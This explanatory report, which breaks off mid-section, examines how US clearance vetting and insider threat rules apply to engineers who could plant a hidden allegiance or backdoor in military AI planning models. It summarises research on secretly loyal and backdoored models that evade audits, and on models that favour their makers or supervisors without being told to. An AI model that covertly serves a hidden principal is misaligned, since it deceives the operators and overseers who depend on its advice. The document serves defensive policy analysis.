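# Insider threat programs and security clearance vetting for military AI engineers

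## Hidden allegiances in military AI and how the United States clears people

The United States government uses security clearance vetting to decide whether a person may see classified information or hold a sensitive job. Organisations use insider threat programs to look for insiders (people with authorised access) who may do harm. Both took their present form largely in response to spies and leakers. To cover the engineers who build and tune AI models for the armed forces, they would also have to deal with someone who changes a model without leaking anything.

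A headquarters might use a language model to draft its plans, comparing courses of action and proposing how to divide fuel, aircraft and surveillance hours among several commands. An engineer on the team that tunes the model could train it to favour one commander in close calls. His units would get the extra tanker aircraft, while a rival's request would drop to fourth on a well-argued list. A staff officer could defend each draft on its merits, and only the engineer would know that anything was wrong.

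The example is hypothetical, but the military already buys AI on a large scale. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cite figures for the Department of Defense. The potential value of its AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023, and their number from 254 to 657. (Since September 2025, when an executive order gave it a second title, the department has also appeared as the Department of War. The two names mean the same body.)

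### What counts as a hidden allegiance

A hidden allegiance is a disposition, trained into a model, to serve a particular person, group or state without the knowledge of the people who operate it. Joe Kwon and colleagues call this a "secret loyalty" in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper for machine-learning researchers. They define a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or, as in the planning case, a commander. Secrecy is as important to the definition as favouritism. If a published specification required the model to put one command first, the other commands and Congress could object, but they can't object to a loyalty they don't know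 about.

An open bias is easier to deal with than a hidden one. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model biased towards the Chinese Communist Party, which they rank as the least worrying kind of tampering because an evaluator who keeps asking about politics will notice the bias. Testers would probably reject a planning model within a week if it praised the same commander in every answer.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a set phrase or sign appears in its input, and then does what the attacker chose in advance. Banerjee and Aarne describe a drone that works properly until its camera picks up a certain marking on a target, and then fails to engage, so testers who do not know the marking would find nothing wrong.

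The essay *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* explains that the maker of a backdoor chooses what the model will do, while the maker of a hidden allegiance chooses only a goal and lets the model decide how to act in each situation. In the headquarters, there would be no password to discover and no single wrong answer that keeps recurring. The commander would get a tanker on Monday but not on Tuesday, because a favour on Tuesday would be conspicuous. In practice the two threats overlap. An allegiance that responds to only one cue and always takes the same form is little more than a backdoor with a beneficiary, so researchers grade allegiances by how many situations trigger them and how many kinds of action can follow.

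A model can also favour someone without anyone having planted the bias. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourably each model treated its own maker compared with the rest. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their makers more favourably; the experiment found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. On a scale where 1 would mean total favour to the maker and total disfavour to everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper do not know whether the companies intended the effect, caused it by accident, or neither. They add that ordinary use would not reveal it. This qualifies Banerjee and Aarne's confidence about open bias, because repeated questioning depends on the tester knowing what to ask about and asking many questions.

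*Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports an effect closer to the planning case. In its experiments, eight frontier models (the most capable of their time) worked in a company under a human supervisor. Without being told to, they gave advice that favoured the supervisor's personal interests, often presenting it as objective business advice. A military headquarters differs from a company, but the result should still make investigators careful. A planning model that works for one commander may favour that commander without anyone having intended it, so finding such a bias would prove little about who caused it. An engineer who had planted the bias could claim that it arose on its own.

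### What researchers have trained into models so far

The most direct evidence that someone can train a hidden allegiance into an AI model comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). For this paper, Lamerton and Roger built the first test models of this kind from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of openly downloadable models from Alibaba, in three sizes up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Under narrow conditions, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of one politician. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

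Lamerton and Roger then tested whether black-box audits, in which the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs, could detect their own altered models. Auditors who did not know which politician to ask about could hardly tell the altered models from untouched ones. Knowing the name helped, but detection stayed low overall. Checks on the training data worked better. They found the planted examples even when these made up a small share of the data, though they raised more false alarms as that share shrank.

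That last finding matters for personnel security because an engineer's colleagues are best placed to read the engineer's training data. But reviewers may still miss tampering when they look at the data. Banerjee and Aarne cite another experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which an automated judge failed to filter out the planted samples even though it had an exact description of the attack.

People disagree about how much harder the planning model would be to build. It would have to use judgement in allotting tankers over a campaign, whereas a politician's name plus an extreme request is a narrow cue. The essay on how secret loyalty differs from backdoors argues that a goal which holds across unfamiliar situations should take considerably more training data than a fixed response, and so give checkers more to find. A commenter objected that large models already know who the likely beneficiaries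 are, what they want and how a covert supporter behaves, so there is little left to teach. The essay's writer agreed that models have this knowledge but maintained that a settled disposition to act on it is harder to instil, and called the size of the difference an open question. The objection is somewhat weaker when the beneficiary is obscure. The commenter accepted that a model would behave less predictably if it knew nothing about the organisation it was meant to serve, and a model will know less about a two-star general than about a government, so an engineer might have to put a good deal about that general into the training data.

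Nobody has yet shown the full version of the planning case, in which a model looks for opportunities on the commander's behalf for months and hides that it is doing so. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but that later models might soon have them.

Later work has changed this assessment only slightly. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, from May 2026, sets three conditions for catastrophic harm. First, an attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty into a model, which Banerjee judges possible already or nearly so. Second, the model must be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to do real damage, which he expects once models can automate AI research. Third, the model must be able to hide the loyalty from its overseers. He is least sure of this condition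 because defenders can read a model's written reasoning and shut off its unmonitored channels, which nobody can do to a human sleeper agent. The forum post *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* reports more varied forms of loyal behaviour, but only in a single small model with a single principal. The research training programme MATS, on its page *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, still describes catastrophic secret loyalties as a future problem.

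None of these works reports a deployed model that schemes for a hidden principal. The closest case Kwon and colleagues cite is xAI's frontier model Grok, which consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described the behaviour as unintended.

The sophistication of today's attacks may matter less to the choice of engineers than it seems to. Banerjee and Aarne observe that a simple backdoor and a scheming loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the tampering may be the same. An engineer who can crudely bias today's model could use the same method to give a later model a more sophisticated loyalty. Insiders also have an advantage over outsiders, because most of the data for the last stages of training is private and generally requires internal access. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, behind nation-states,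 and note that the two overlap when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee.

Banerjee, however, worries more about states and company leaders than about a lone engineer. He thinks it will probably be too hard for one researcher to train a loyalty into a model without a great deal of help from AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) also gives more weight to states and company leaders, and it puts the greatest risk with the heads of AI projects.

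### Disclosing information and altering a system

Information security distinguishes between confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who should not have it, and integrity, which means protecting data and systems from unauthorised changes. Stealing a model's weights (its parameters, in effect the model itself) breaches confidentiality, while secretly retraining the model breaches its integrity. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a framework from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights gives AI developers at least the beginnings of a defence for confidentiality, but that nothing comparable exists for integrity.

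The best-known failures of American vetting are all breaches of confidentiality by people who held clearances at the time. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, passed hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large number of files about its surveillance programmes in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents in an online chat group until the FBI arrested him in 2023.

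How much vetting can do about a planted allegiance depends on whether the lessons of these cases, which involved leaking information, also apply to tampering with AI. They should in one respect, because vetting is a judgment about people, and the motives that Banerjee and Aarne list for insiders who tamper with AI (ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance) could also drive someone to leak. If undeclared contact with a foreign service is a warning sign in an analyst, it is also one in an engineer.

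The acts themselves have less in common. To get information out, a leaker copies, prints, photographs or uploads material when his job does not call for it. The engineer in the planning case handles training data as a normal part of the job, and the finished product goes where it is supposed to go. Leaks also tend to surface. Snowden's documents appeared in newspapers, and Teixeira's spread from one chat group to others until officials noticed. Hanssen's spying took two decades to surface, but a foreign service held the stolen papers, and somebody in that service could betray him. With an altered model there may be no such second party, since only the engineer knows about the change if the commander is unaware of the favour.

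### How the government clears a person

*Federal Workforce* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, lists the decisions made in personnel vetting: whether a person is eligible for classified information or a sensitive position, whether he is suitable or fit for government employment or contract work, and whether he may use an agency's systems and buildings. Only a decision that a person is eligible for classified information is a security clearance. The study names preventing unauthorised disclosure as a particular benefit of vetting as a whole, but does not single out tampering.

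The three clearance levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, match the classification of documents, which depends on how badly disclosure would damage national security. Some Top Secret work also requires access to sensitive compartmented information, a category for intelligence sources and methods, and the Department of Energy has its own L and Q access for nuclear matters. These categories don't reflect the harm a person could do by changing something. The designation of the job comes closer, because a position can count as sensitive based on the harm its holder could do, even if he never opens a classified file. That designation determines the depth of the investigation.

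The government is moving from five tiers of investigation to three under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a vetting reform that began in 2018, when the backlog was about 725,000 cases. According to GAO, each new tier corresponds to certain jobs and levels of access. "Public trust" positions carry responsibility for such things as public money or safety but do not necessarily involve secrets.

| Tier of investigation | Positions | Access it can support |
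|---|---|---|
| Low | Low-risk, non-sensitive | Buildings and computer systems |
| Moderate | Moderate-risk public trust; noncritical sensitive | Confidential, Secret, L |
| High | High-risk public trust; critical or special sensitive | Top Secret, sensitive compartmented information, Q |

The change was still incomplete in May 2025, mainly because a new computer system for background investigations was delayed. The system's development plan runs into fiscal year 2027.

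The process for clearing an engineer to tune a classified planning model begins when the agency designates the position. The agency or the cleared contractor that employs the candidate must then sponsor the candidate, since individuals cannot apply for a clearance on their own. The candidate fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, police record and misuse of computers. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for the higher levels, interview the candidate and people who know him. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, carries out most of these investigations for the entire government.

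A preliminary decision, or interim clearance, lets an employer put a new engineer on a project before the investigation ends. An estimated 45 percent of contractors told GAO that they were getting these decisions faster than before. Interim clearances help companies that are short of staff, but they also mean that someone may work on a model before he has been fully vetted.

In the next step, adjudication, an official decides whether the person is eligible by weighing the file against thirteen written guidelines, which include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances and the use of information technology. DCSA also usually makes this decision for the department's own staff and for contractors. Even then, to see classified information, an eligible engineer must also need it for the work and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

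Clearance holders used to face a new investigation every few years. Under continuous vetting, automated checks of government and public records now run all the time, and someone looks further into alerts, such as one about an arrest. By January 2025 the council in charge of the reform had reported that all national security personnel were enrolled. The employer's insider threat program also monitors conduct at work through sources such as computer records and reports by colleagues. If either raises a serious doubt about an engineer, the agency can suspend the engineer's access while it investigates. It can then restore access or revoke the clearance, and the engineer may contest a revocation.

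This sequence begins only if an agency designates a job as sensitive or the work involves classified information. Otherwise, there is no Standard Form 86, no adjudicator and no continuous vetting. An engineer at a commercial AI firm may go through none of this vetting while training a general model that the armed forces will later buy.

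## Which engineering jobs can alter a model, and which require a clearance

The armed forces already run general models of this kind on classified networks. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that the Department of Defense signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes, which became the basis of the AI tools now on those networks. The department later fell out with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In September 2026 its head of research, Emil Michael, said that the move to other companies' models was about 90 percent complete (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Each time the department changes supplier, a different company's engineers work on the model.

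The department's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, also depends on commercial firms. Its ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government are custom variants of commercial models, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. Many people who can change a military model have therefore never worked for the military.

### Who can change a model at each stage

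Firms divide the work differently, but most have some version of these jobs.

| Job | What the holder can change | Who would normally see the work |
|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers and collectors | Some of the text and code from which the model first learns | Staff who filter and sample the data |
| Labellers | Ratings of the model's answers, and sample answers | Supervisors who compare labellers with one another |
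| Pretraining staff | The mix of data and the code for the first, largest training run | Many colleagues, through shared code and measurements |
| Fine-tuners and writers of reward rules | Examples, scoring rules and written principles that shape behaviour | A small team, perhaps a single reviewer |
| Evaluators | The tests and the account of the results, but not the model | Managers who decide on release |
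| Release engineers | Which version the customer gets, and its standing instructions | Other release staff and whoever approves the release |
| Cluster administrators | Files on the training computers, sometimes including the logs | Other administrators |
| Executives | Any of the above, by giving orders or waiving security rules | Subordinates who carry out the orders |

Much pretraining data comes from the public internet, so people outside the firm can tamper with it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that outsiders cannot control whether their material gets past the filters or has the effect they want. The staff who choose the data and write the filters are much better placed to do both. The volume of data gives less protection than one might expect. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, which Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to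 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether anyone could plant a sophisticated allegiance during pretraining, since that may take finer control over the model's behaviour.

Fine-tuning gives a few people that finer control. A reward rule scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some firms also write a document of principles, called a constitution or model specification, and have another AI model rate answers against it. Changing one sentence in this document can affect a very large number of ratings. The engineer in the planning case works on fine-tuning. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that firms check fine-tuning data less strictly than pretraining data because they expect attackers to come from outside.

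Labellers work on the same stage, but each has much less power. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee thinks an attacker is unlikely to work through them, because they are anonymous and corrupting enough of them would probably leave evidence. A supervisor who writes the instructions for a hundred labellers has more influence than any one of them.

Evaluators cannot plant an allegiance in a model, but they can fail to detect one. A tester who never gave the planning model the same request from two different commanders could approve it in good faith without noticing that it favored one of them.

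Banerjee and Aarne's main worry about the release stage is that someone could swap one finished model for another. They recommend that firms digitally sign each saved version so that a swap can be detected. Banerjee expects that an insider would struggle to get an altered version adopted as a firm's main model, because several teams would normally have to agree. A military variant may be less protected in this way if a small team tunes and releases it for a single customer.

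Seniority does not reliably show who has the most power over a model. Executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence reviews of their own decisions. Junior engineers work directly with the data, training process and weights, and Banerjee and Aarne note that their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

### How an agency designates a federal job

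If the planning model's engineer were a civil servant, the agency would have to designate the job using the test in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015), usually called part 1400. A job is a national security position if its nature means that the holder could have a material adverse effect on national security. Jobs that require access to classified information count automatically, as do others, such as those that involve developing military plans or controlling access to important information systems.

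The agency then chooses one of three levels:

- **Noncritical-sensitive**, if the holder could cause significant or serious damage.
- **Critical-sensitive**, if the damage could be exceptionally grave.
- **Special-sensitive**, if it could be inestimable.

Neither of the first two levels requires access to classified information. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which administers the civil service, publishes the *Position Designation System* (2017), a guide to the ratings.

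Several of the examples of critical-sensitive jobs in part 1400 come close to the engineer's work. One covers the development or approval of war plans. Another covers people with "the ability to act independently without detection to compromise or exploit" critical infrastructure. That wording describes the engineer almost exactly, but part 1400 defines critical infrastructure by what would happen if it stopped working. The definition does not address a model that keeps working and produces good plans while favouring one commander. A third example fits better. It covers jobs on mission-critical systems whose compromise would do exceptionally grave damage to essential government operations. An agency could probably use it to designate the engineer's job as critical-sensitive without any new law.

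A job's rating depends largely on how well the rater understands the job. The rater starts from a position description, and "builds decision-support tools" gives little indication that the person in the job could skew the allocation of tanker aircraft. Part 1400 gave agencies until July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT appeared, to reassess their existing jobs, and it sets no later date for a general review.

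The rule is also mandatory only for most of the civil service. Agencies may choose to extend it to contractor positions where the law allows.

### Why a contractor's clearance depends on access to secrets

Companies face a different test under the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs how contractors protect classified information. Before a company asks the government to clear an employee, it must determine that the employee's access is essential to work on a classified contract. Access means the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information. The company must request clearances for as few people as possible and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. An AI firm therefore could not request clearances for all its fine-tuners just as a precaution.

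Part 117 also applies when a contractor's workers don't need to know secrets but can't reasonably be prevented from seeing or overhearing them. A technician who repairs the air conditioning in a room where war plans are kept may therefore need a clearance, while the engineer who trained the model that drafts the plans may not. The engineer can work in an ordinary office with only unclassified data, finish before anyone installs the model on a classified network, and receive no secrets from that network afterward.

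The firm itself may need a facility clearance, which is a decision that a company is eligible for access to classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a firm cannot apply on its own behalf, so an agency or an already cleared company must sponsor it. The firm's senior management official, its facility security officer and the head of its insider threat program must hold clearances, along with any other key managers the government names.

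The government can let a firm exclude its remaining key managers from classified information instead. Under part 117, the firm's board must then affirm that the manager will have no access and cannot adversely affect how the firm performs its classified contracts. A chief scientist who ran pretraining but had no role in the military contract might seem to meet both conditions, even though his decisions shaped the model the contract relies on. Officials could refuse the exclusion only if they considered training the base model part of performing the contract.

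Part 117 does address this kind of harm in its rules on foreign ownership. Officials must assess whether a foreign interest could adversely affect the performance of a classified contract, as well as whether it could obtain secrets. There is no equivalent rule under which an individual engineer's power over a product is a reason to give him a clearance.

### A supply chain of 400 people

A hypothetical supply chain illustrates the gap between the two tests. A commercial AI firm trains a general model with help from a labelling subcontractor. An integrator, a company that fits other companies' products into government systems, tunes the model on classified plans and connects it to a headquarters' planning software. A military unit then uses the model. The AI firm has a facility clearance because a few of its engineers support the installation on the classified network.

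All the figures below are invented. A person "can alter the model" if their job lets them make any change, however small, to its training data, scoring rules, weights, instructions or released version.

| Organisation and job | People | Can alter the model | Must hold a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI firm: data and pretraining | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| AI firm: fine-tuning and reward rules | 40 | 40 | 0 |
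| AI firm: evaluation | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| AI firm: release and cluster administration | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| AI firm: engineers on the classified network | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| AI firm: executives | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| AI firm: security officials | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AI firm: sales, legal and other staff | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelling subcontractor | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Integrator: engineers | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Integrator: support staff who handle classified plans | 15 | 0 | 15 |
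| Military unit: system managers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Military unit: planners | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | **400** | **292** | **98** |

Only 51 people can alter the model and also need a clearance. Another 241 can alter it without a clearance (the 100 at the labelling subcontractor and 141 at the AI firm). A further 47 need clearances but cannot alter the model. Most of them are the unit's planners, who could leak the plans but could not change how the model writes them.

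The split between cleared and uncleared engineers depends on where the work takes place. If the integrator did all the fine-tuning inside the classified network, more of the people with detailed control over the model's behaviour would hold clearances, though they would still start from a model that uncleared people had built. If the AI firm delivered a finished military variant, the integrator might do little beyond installing it, in which case the most thoroughly vetted people would have the least influence over its behaviour.

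### Designating jobs by power over the model

The argument for using the federal test more widely is that an engineer can do the same harm whoever employs him. A civil servant and a commercial engineer could write the same reward rule for the same planning model. The agency would have to rate the civil servant's job by its potential for harm, but it could ignore the commercial engineer's job if the work involved no secrets.

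*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting advanced AI from hostile states, offers a private-sector precedent for a different approach. It ranks a firm's staff in five levels by their access to the firm's most capable models and critical systems. It also says firms may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers, to vet people well enough.

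Agencies could begin by using their existing power to extend part 1400 to contractor positions. This would lead to an investigation and a decision about the person's fitness for a sensitive job, without giving that person any classified information. It should work reasonably well for people who tune a model under a military contract, but less well for those who build the base model, because they make a product for the general market and may not hold a contractor position at all. Some may also have left the firm before the military bought the model, and designating their old jobs would then be too late.

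Cost is the oldest objection. OPM's *Designation of National Security Positions in the Competitive Service, and Related Matters* (2015), the notice that introduced part 1400, records that a union raised the issue, and that one agency warned of substantial costs if it had to start every new investigation within 14 working days of changing a job's rating. The limit remains in the rule, but agencies can ask for more time if they face severe shortages of staff or money.

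The cost of designation depends on which jobs agencies include. In the invented supply chain, investigating all 241 uncleared people who can alter the model would raise the number of vetted people from 98 to 339. Vetting most of the 100 people at the labelling subcontractor would add expense but little security. If an agency counted only people who could make a substantial change alone, or override the controls on it, it might choose 10 people from data and pretraining, 20 fine-tuners, 10 release engineers and administrators, and the six uncleared executives. That would add 46 people to the 98 who already need clearances, an increase of about half.

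Delay is harder to limit. Michael told Vincent that the leading AI company can change from month to month, so the department needs several suppliers. With four suppliers of the same hypothetical size, the agency would have to investigate 184 people instead of 46. Part 1400 would allow the agency to let existing staff keep working during their investigations, which would avoid delaying a model, but an engineer might then finish training the model before his investigation was complete.

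The objection about talent is the hardest to weigh because we can only guess how many engineers or firms would leave until an agency tries it. Some engineers would refuse to give the government their financial and personal histories. Part 117 also allows non-citizens access to classified information only in rare cases, though a designation without classified access would not have to restrict them in this way. But a firm might still decide that military work isn't worth the trouble, and the department could end up with a better-vetted workforce but a worse model.

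These objections are strong against vetting everyone who touches a model, but much weaker against vetting only the few people who have the power to act alone. Firms could shorten that list further through two-person control, since an engineer who needs a competent colleague's approval for every change has less power to act alone. Executives would probably stay on the list because they can often waive the approval requirement.

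## Screening an engineer before granting access

Once an agency has put the planning model's engineer on its list of people to vet, it has to decide whether to trust him. Suppose he already believes that one general should get priority for aircraft and fuel, and has told nobody. He has not yet worked on the model, so there is no tampering to find. Investigators can only look for signs in his past, and an adjudicator has to judge what they mean.

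### What investigators collect

Investigators work from Standard Form 86, on which the engineer names some of the people they will interview. They also contact his past employers and review his finances. Agencies may look at his public social media posts, and some jobs require a polygraph test. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* lists separate directives for social media checks and polygraph tests.

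The Director of National Intelligence, who heads clearance policy as Security Executive Agent, set the rules for judging the results in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4. SEAD 4 notes that the process depends on applicants supplying relevant information about themselves, so a deliberate lie on the form can count against an applicant even if the truth would not.

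SEAD 4 treats a missing employment check, financial review or interview with the applicant as a significant gap in an investigation. The agency may still clear the applicant and record the case as an exception.

A thorough investigation of the engineer would probably produce a favorable file. His employers would confirm when he worked there and praise his performance. A colleague might remember that he admired the general, but only if an investigator asked, and such admiration is common.

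### How an adjudicator weighs the file

SEAD 4 has thirteen guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline describes a concern, then lists facts that may disqualify an applicant and facts that may reduce the concern. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was, why they did it and whether they are likely to do it again. This is called the "whole-person concept". Any remaining doubt must count against the applicant.

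The guidelines apply to people in sensitive positions as well as to people with access to classified information. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), as amended, also applies them to contractors' employees. So if an agency designated a commercial engineer's job as sensitive, the adjudicator would already have a standard to use.

Most of the thirteen guidelines are about general reliability. An engineer who drinks heavily, hides an arrest or took a former employer's source code may have trouble under one or more of them. It is sensible to check for these things, because someone who has broken trust once may do it again. But the checks do little to identify a sober, solvent and honest-seeming engineer whose only secret is whom he wants the model to serve. Five of the guidelines come closer to addressing that question.

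**Allegiance.** SEAD 4 states, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." These include support for sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition. They also include association or sympathy with people who use force, or other illegal or unconstitutional means, to influence the government or stop officials from doing their jobs. If the engineer belonged to a group that wanted the general to seize power, he might have left evidence such as messages, donations or records of meetings, and an adjudicator could deny him a clearance because of it.

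An engineer's private preference for one commander over another would leave no such evidence. The commander he prefers is a lawful officer, and the engineer may think that helping him is patriotic. If an investigator asked the engineer whether he was loyal to the United States, he could sincerely say yes. An ideological loyalty is easier to find if the engineer has acted on it in public, but lawful political activity is not a reason for refusal under this guideline.

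Under the foreign influence guideline, the adjudicator looks for foreign relatives, friends, business interests or intelligence contacts that could divide a person's loyalty or expose them to pressure. An engineer working for a foreign state may have undeclared contacts, unexplained trips or a relative whom that state can threaten. This guideline is the best developed, and probably the most useful against a recruited agent.

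Checking for foreign ties is less useful against someone who might volunteer to spy but has not yet approached anyone. It also casts suspicion on many loyal people, since having a parent abroad is far more common than spying for the parent's country. An adjudicator can excuse such ties if they are casual or if the applicant's ties to the United States are much stronger. Foreign birth is also a poor guide. Secrecy News reported that 65 percent of known American spies were native-born, citing a 2008 government-sponsored study.

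The guideline also includes a condition that fits theft better than sabotage. It describes a conflict between a person's duty to protect information or technology and his wish to help a foreigner by providing it. An engineer who wanted to help a foreign state by altering a model would not be providing either, though an adjudicator could still refuse him under the guideline's broader wording on divided allegiance.

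The **foreign preference** guideline concerns what a person does for another country, such as taking a post in its government or concealing that they hold its passport. Dual citizenship alone doesn't disqualify anyone. SEAD 4 says that a person who prefers another country may make harmful decisions as well as give away information. The concern about decisions is relevant to engineers because they have power over a model. But screeners need evidence of such conduct, and a careful agent avoids foreign government posts and passports. The guideline also doesn't cover loyalty to an American general.

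**Financial considerations.** Debts, unpaid taxes, gambling and unexplained wealth can all disqualify an applicant. An engineer who needs money may be open to a bribe, and one who has already taken a bribe may spend more than he earns. Such spending is harder to spot when the engineer is well paid, because his salary could explain an expensive car.

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. The study used a database kept by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Department of Defense set up after a run of spy cases in 1985. Money was a motive for 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s but only 28 percent of those who began in 1990 or later. In the later group, divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22 percent, and 68 percent received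 no payment.

An earlier PERSEREC count found loyalty to be a more prominent motive. Of 37 Americans known to have spied since 1990, 17 acted solely or mainly from ideology or allegiance to a foreign power or cause, and 10 from money, according to The Washington Times (2008). The two counts are hard to compare because Herbig's later group has 67 people and covers more kinds of offence. An unpaid spy may still have a selfish motive. *Treason 101*, a security-training guide that gives older figures, says that almost half of the offenders received nothing, partly because some were arrested early. Even so, an adjudicator who relied on bank records would miss many spies and learn nothing about an engineer who expected no reward.

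**Use of information technology.** Only this guideline comes close to describing the engineer's act. Its disqualifying conditions include unauthorised modification or manipulation of a computer system or its data. If he had inserted hidden code into a product at his last company, and the company knew, an adjudicator could treat it as a serious warning.

But the guideline depends on earlier misuse, and a first-time offender has none. The word "unauthorised" is also hard to apply to an engineer whose job includes changing training data. SEAD 4 also allows an adjudicator to excuse minor misuse committed only to work more efficiently, which is fairly common among programmers.

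Together, these guidelines give an adjudicator a fair chance of identifying an engineer whom a foreign service has already recruited, and some chance of identifying a member of an organised and violent faction. They give very little chance of identifying an engineer who is privately loyal to an American leader.

### The Snowden case

Edward Snowden went through this kind of screening several times. The fullest official account of it is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), which the committee released with many redactions. Adjudicators judged Snowden under earlier versions of the guidelines. The Director of National Intelligence signed the current ones in December 2016, after his case, as the Department of Energy noted when it adopted them.

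Edward Snowden first applied for a Top Secret clearance in 2005, aged 21, when a University of Maryland language research centre sponsored him for a job at its reception desk. The only adverse information the investigation found was that a woman who knew him did not recommend him for access. He had sought counselling, and his counsellor recommended him for a position of trust without reservation. He passed a polygraph and got the job. Four months later he left for the contractor BAE Systems, where he worked on a CIA contract, and in August 2006 the CIA hired him as an entry-level communications technician.

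While he was posted abroad for the CIA, a supervisor noted six counselling sessions about his behaviour in the seven months to April 2008. He altered the agency's performance-review software, apparently only to change the font, and the CIA recalled him for a talk with the head of its technical officers in Europe. In late 2008 he travelled home against orders, and his supervisors recommended that he not return to the post.

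In March 2009 his next employer, Perot Systems, a contractor that Dell bought later that year, still sponsored him for a job at the National Security Agency (NSA). On 31 March NSA security staff looked him up in Scattered Castles, the clearance database that the intelligence agencies share. They found nothing adverse and approved him a week later. About three weeks after their check, a new entry appeared that might have led them to reject him, but the database failed to alert them. The public version of the committee's review redacts the entry's contents, and the committee could not tell whether the NSA would have acted on it.

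The entry led the CIA to refuse Snowden access in 2010, when Dell tried to move him to work there. Dell put him on leave for three months and then gave him a job that needed no clearance, supporting a CIA contract. Despite the entry, he remained eligible to work in another agency's systems.

#### The 2011 reinvestigation

Snowden was due for a periodic reinvestigation in late 2010. A contractor working for OPM finished it in May 2011 and reported nothing adverse. After the leaks, the National Counterintelligence Executive, then the government's senior counterintelligence office, reviewed the file and called it incomplete.

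The investigators did not try to verify Snowden's employment at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there. He reported a past security violation, and they took his word for what had happened. They interviewed no character references beyond the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. Calling his former supervisors was an ordinary part of the job and could have alerted the NSA to the CIA's concerns.

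#### His access as an administrator

In early 2012 Snowden took a job with Dell as a systems administrator at the NSA's centre in Hawaii. He first had to take another polygraph test. The result was inconclusive, but he passed when the NSA tested him again. He moved to Hawaii at the end of March.

On 12 July Snowden began copying documents in bulk. His job involved moving many files between servers, so the copying did not set off the NSA's alerts for unusual traffic. He used download tools that the agency kept for its administrators, and searched other employees' network drives with his administrator's privileges. He also asked several colleagues for their security credentials, which gave him access to files he could not open with his own. One of them later lost his clearance. When a fellow administrator asked why his drive was taking up so much space, Snowden gave an explanation that matched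 his duties. The committee later directed the NSA to adopt a two-person rule for some administrators.

In March 2013 Edward Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents. In May he told his supervisor that he needed two weeks' leave for medical treatment, and flew to Hong Kong. The first newspaper story based on the documents appeared on 5 June. By the House Intelligence Committee's count, he had removed about 1.5 million documents.

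#### What people dispute about the committee's account

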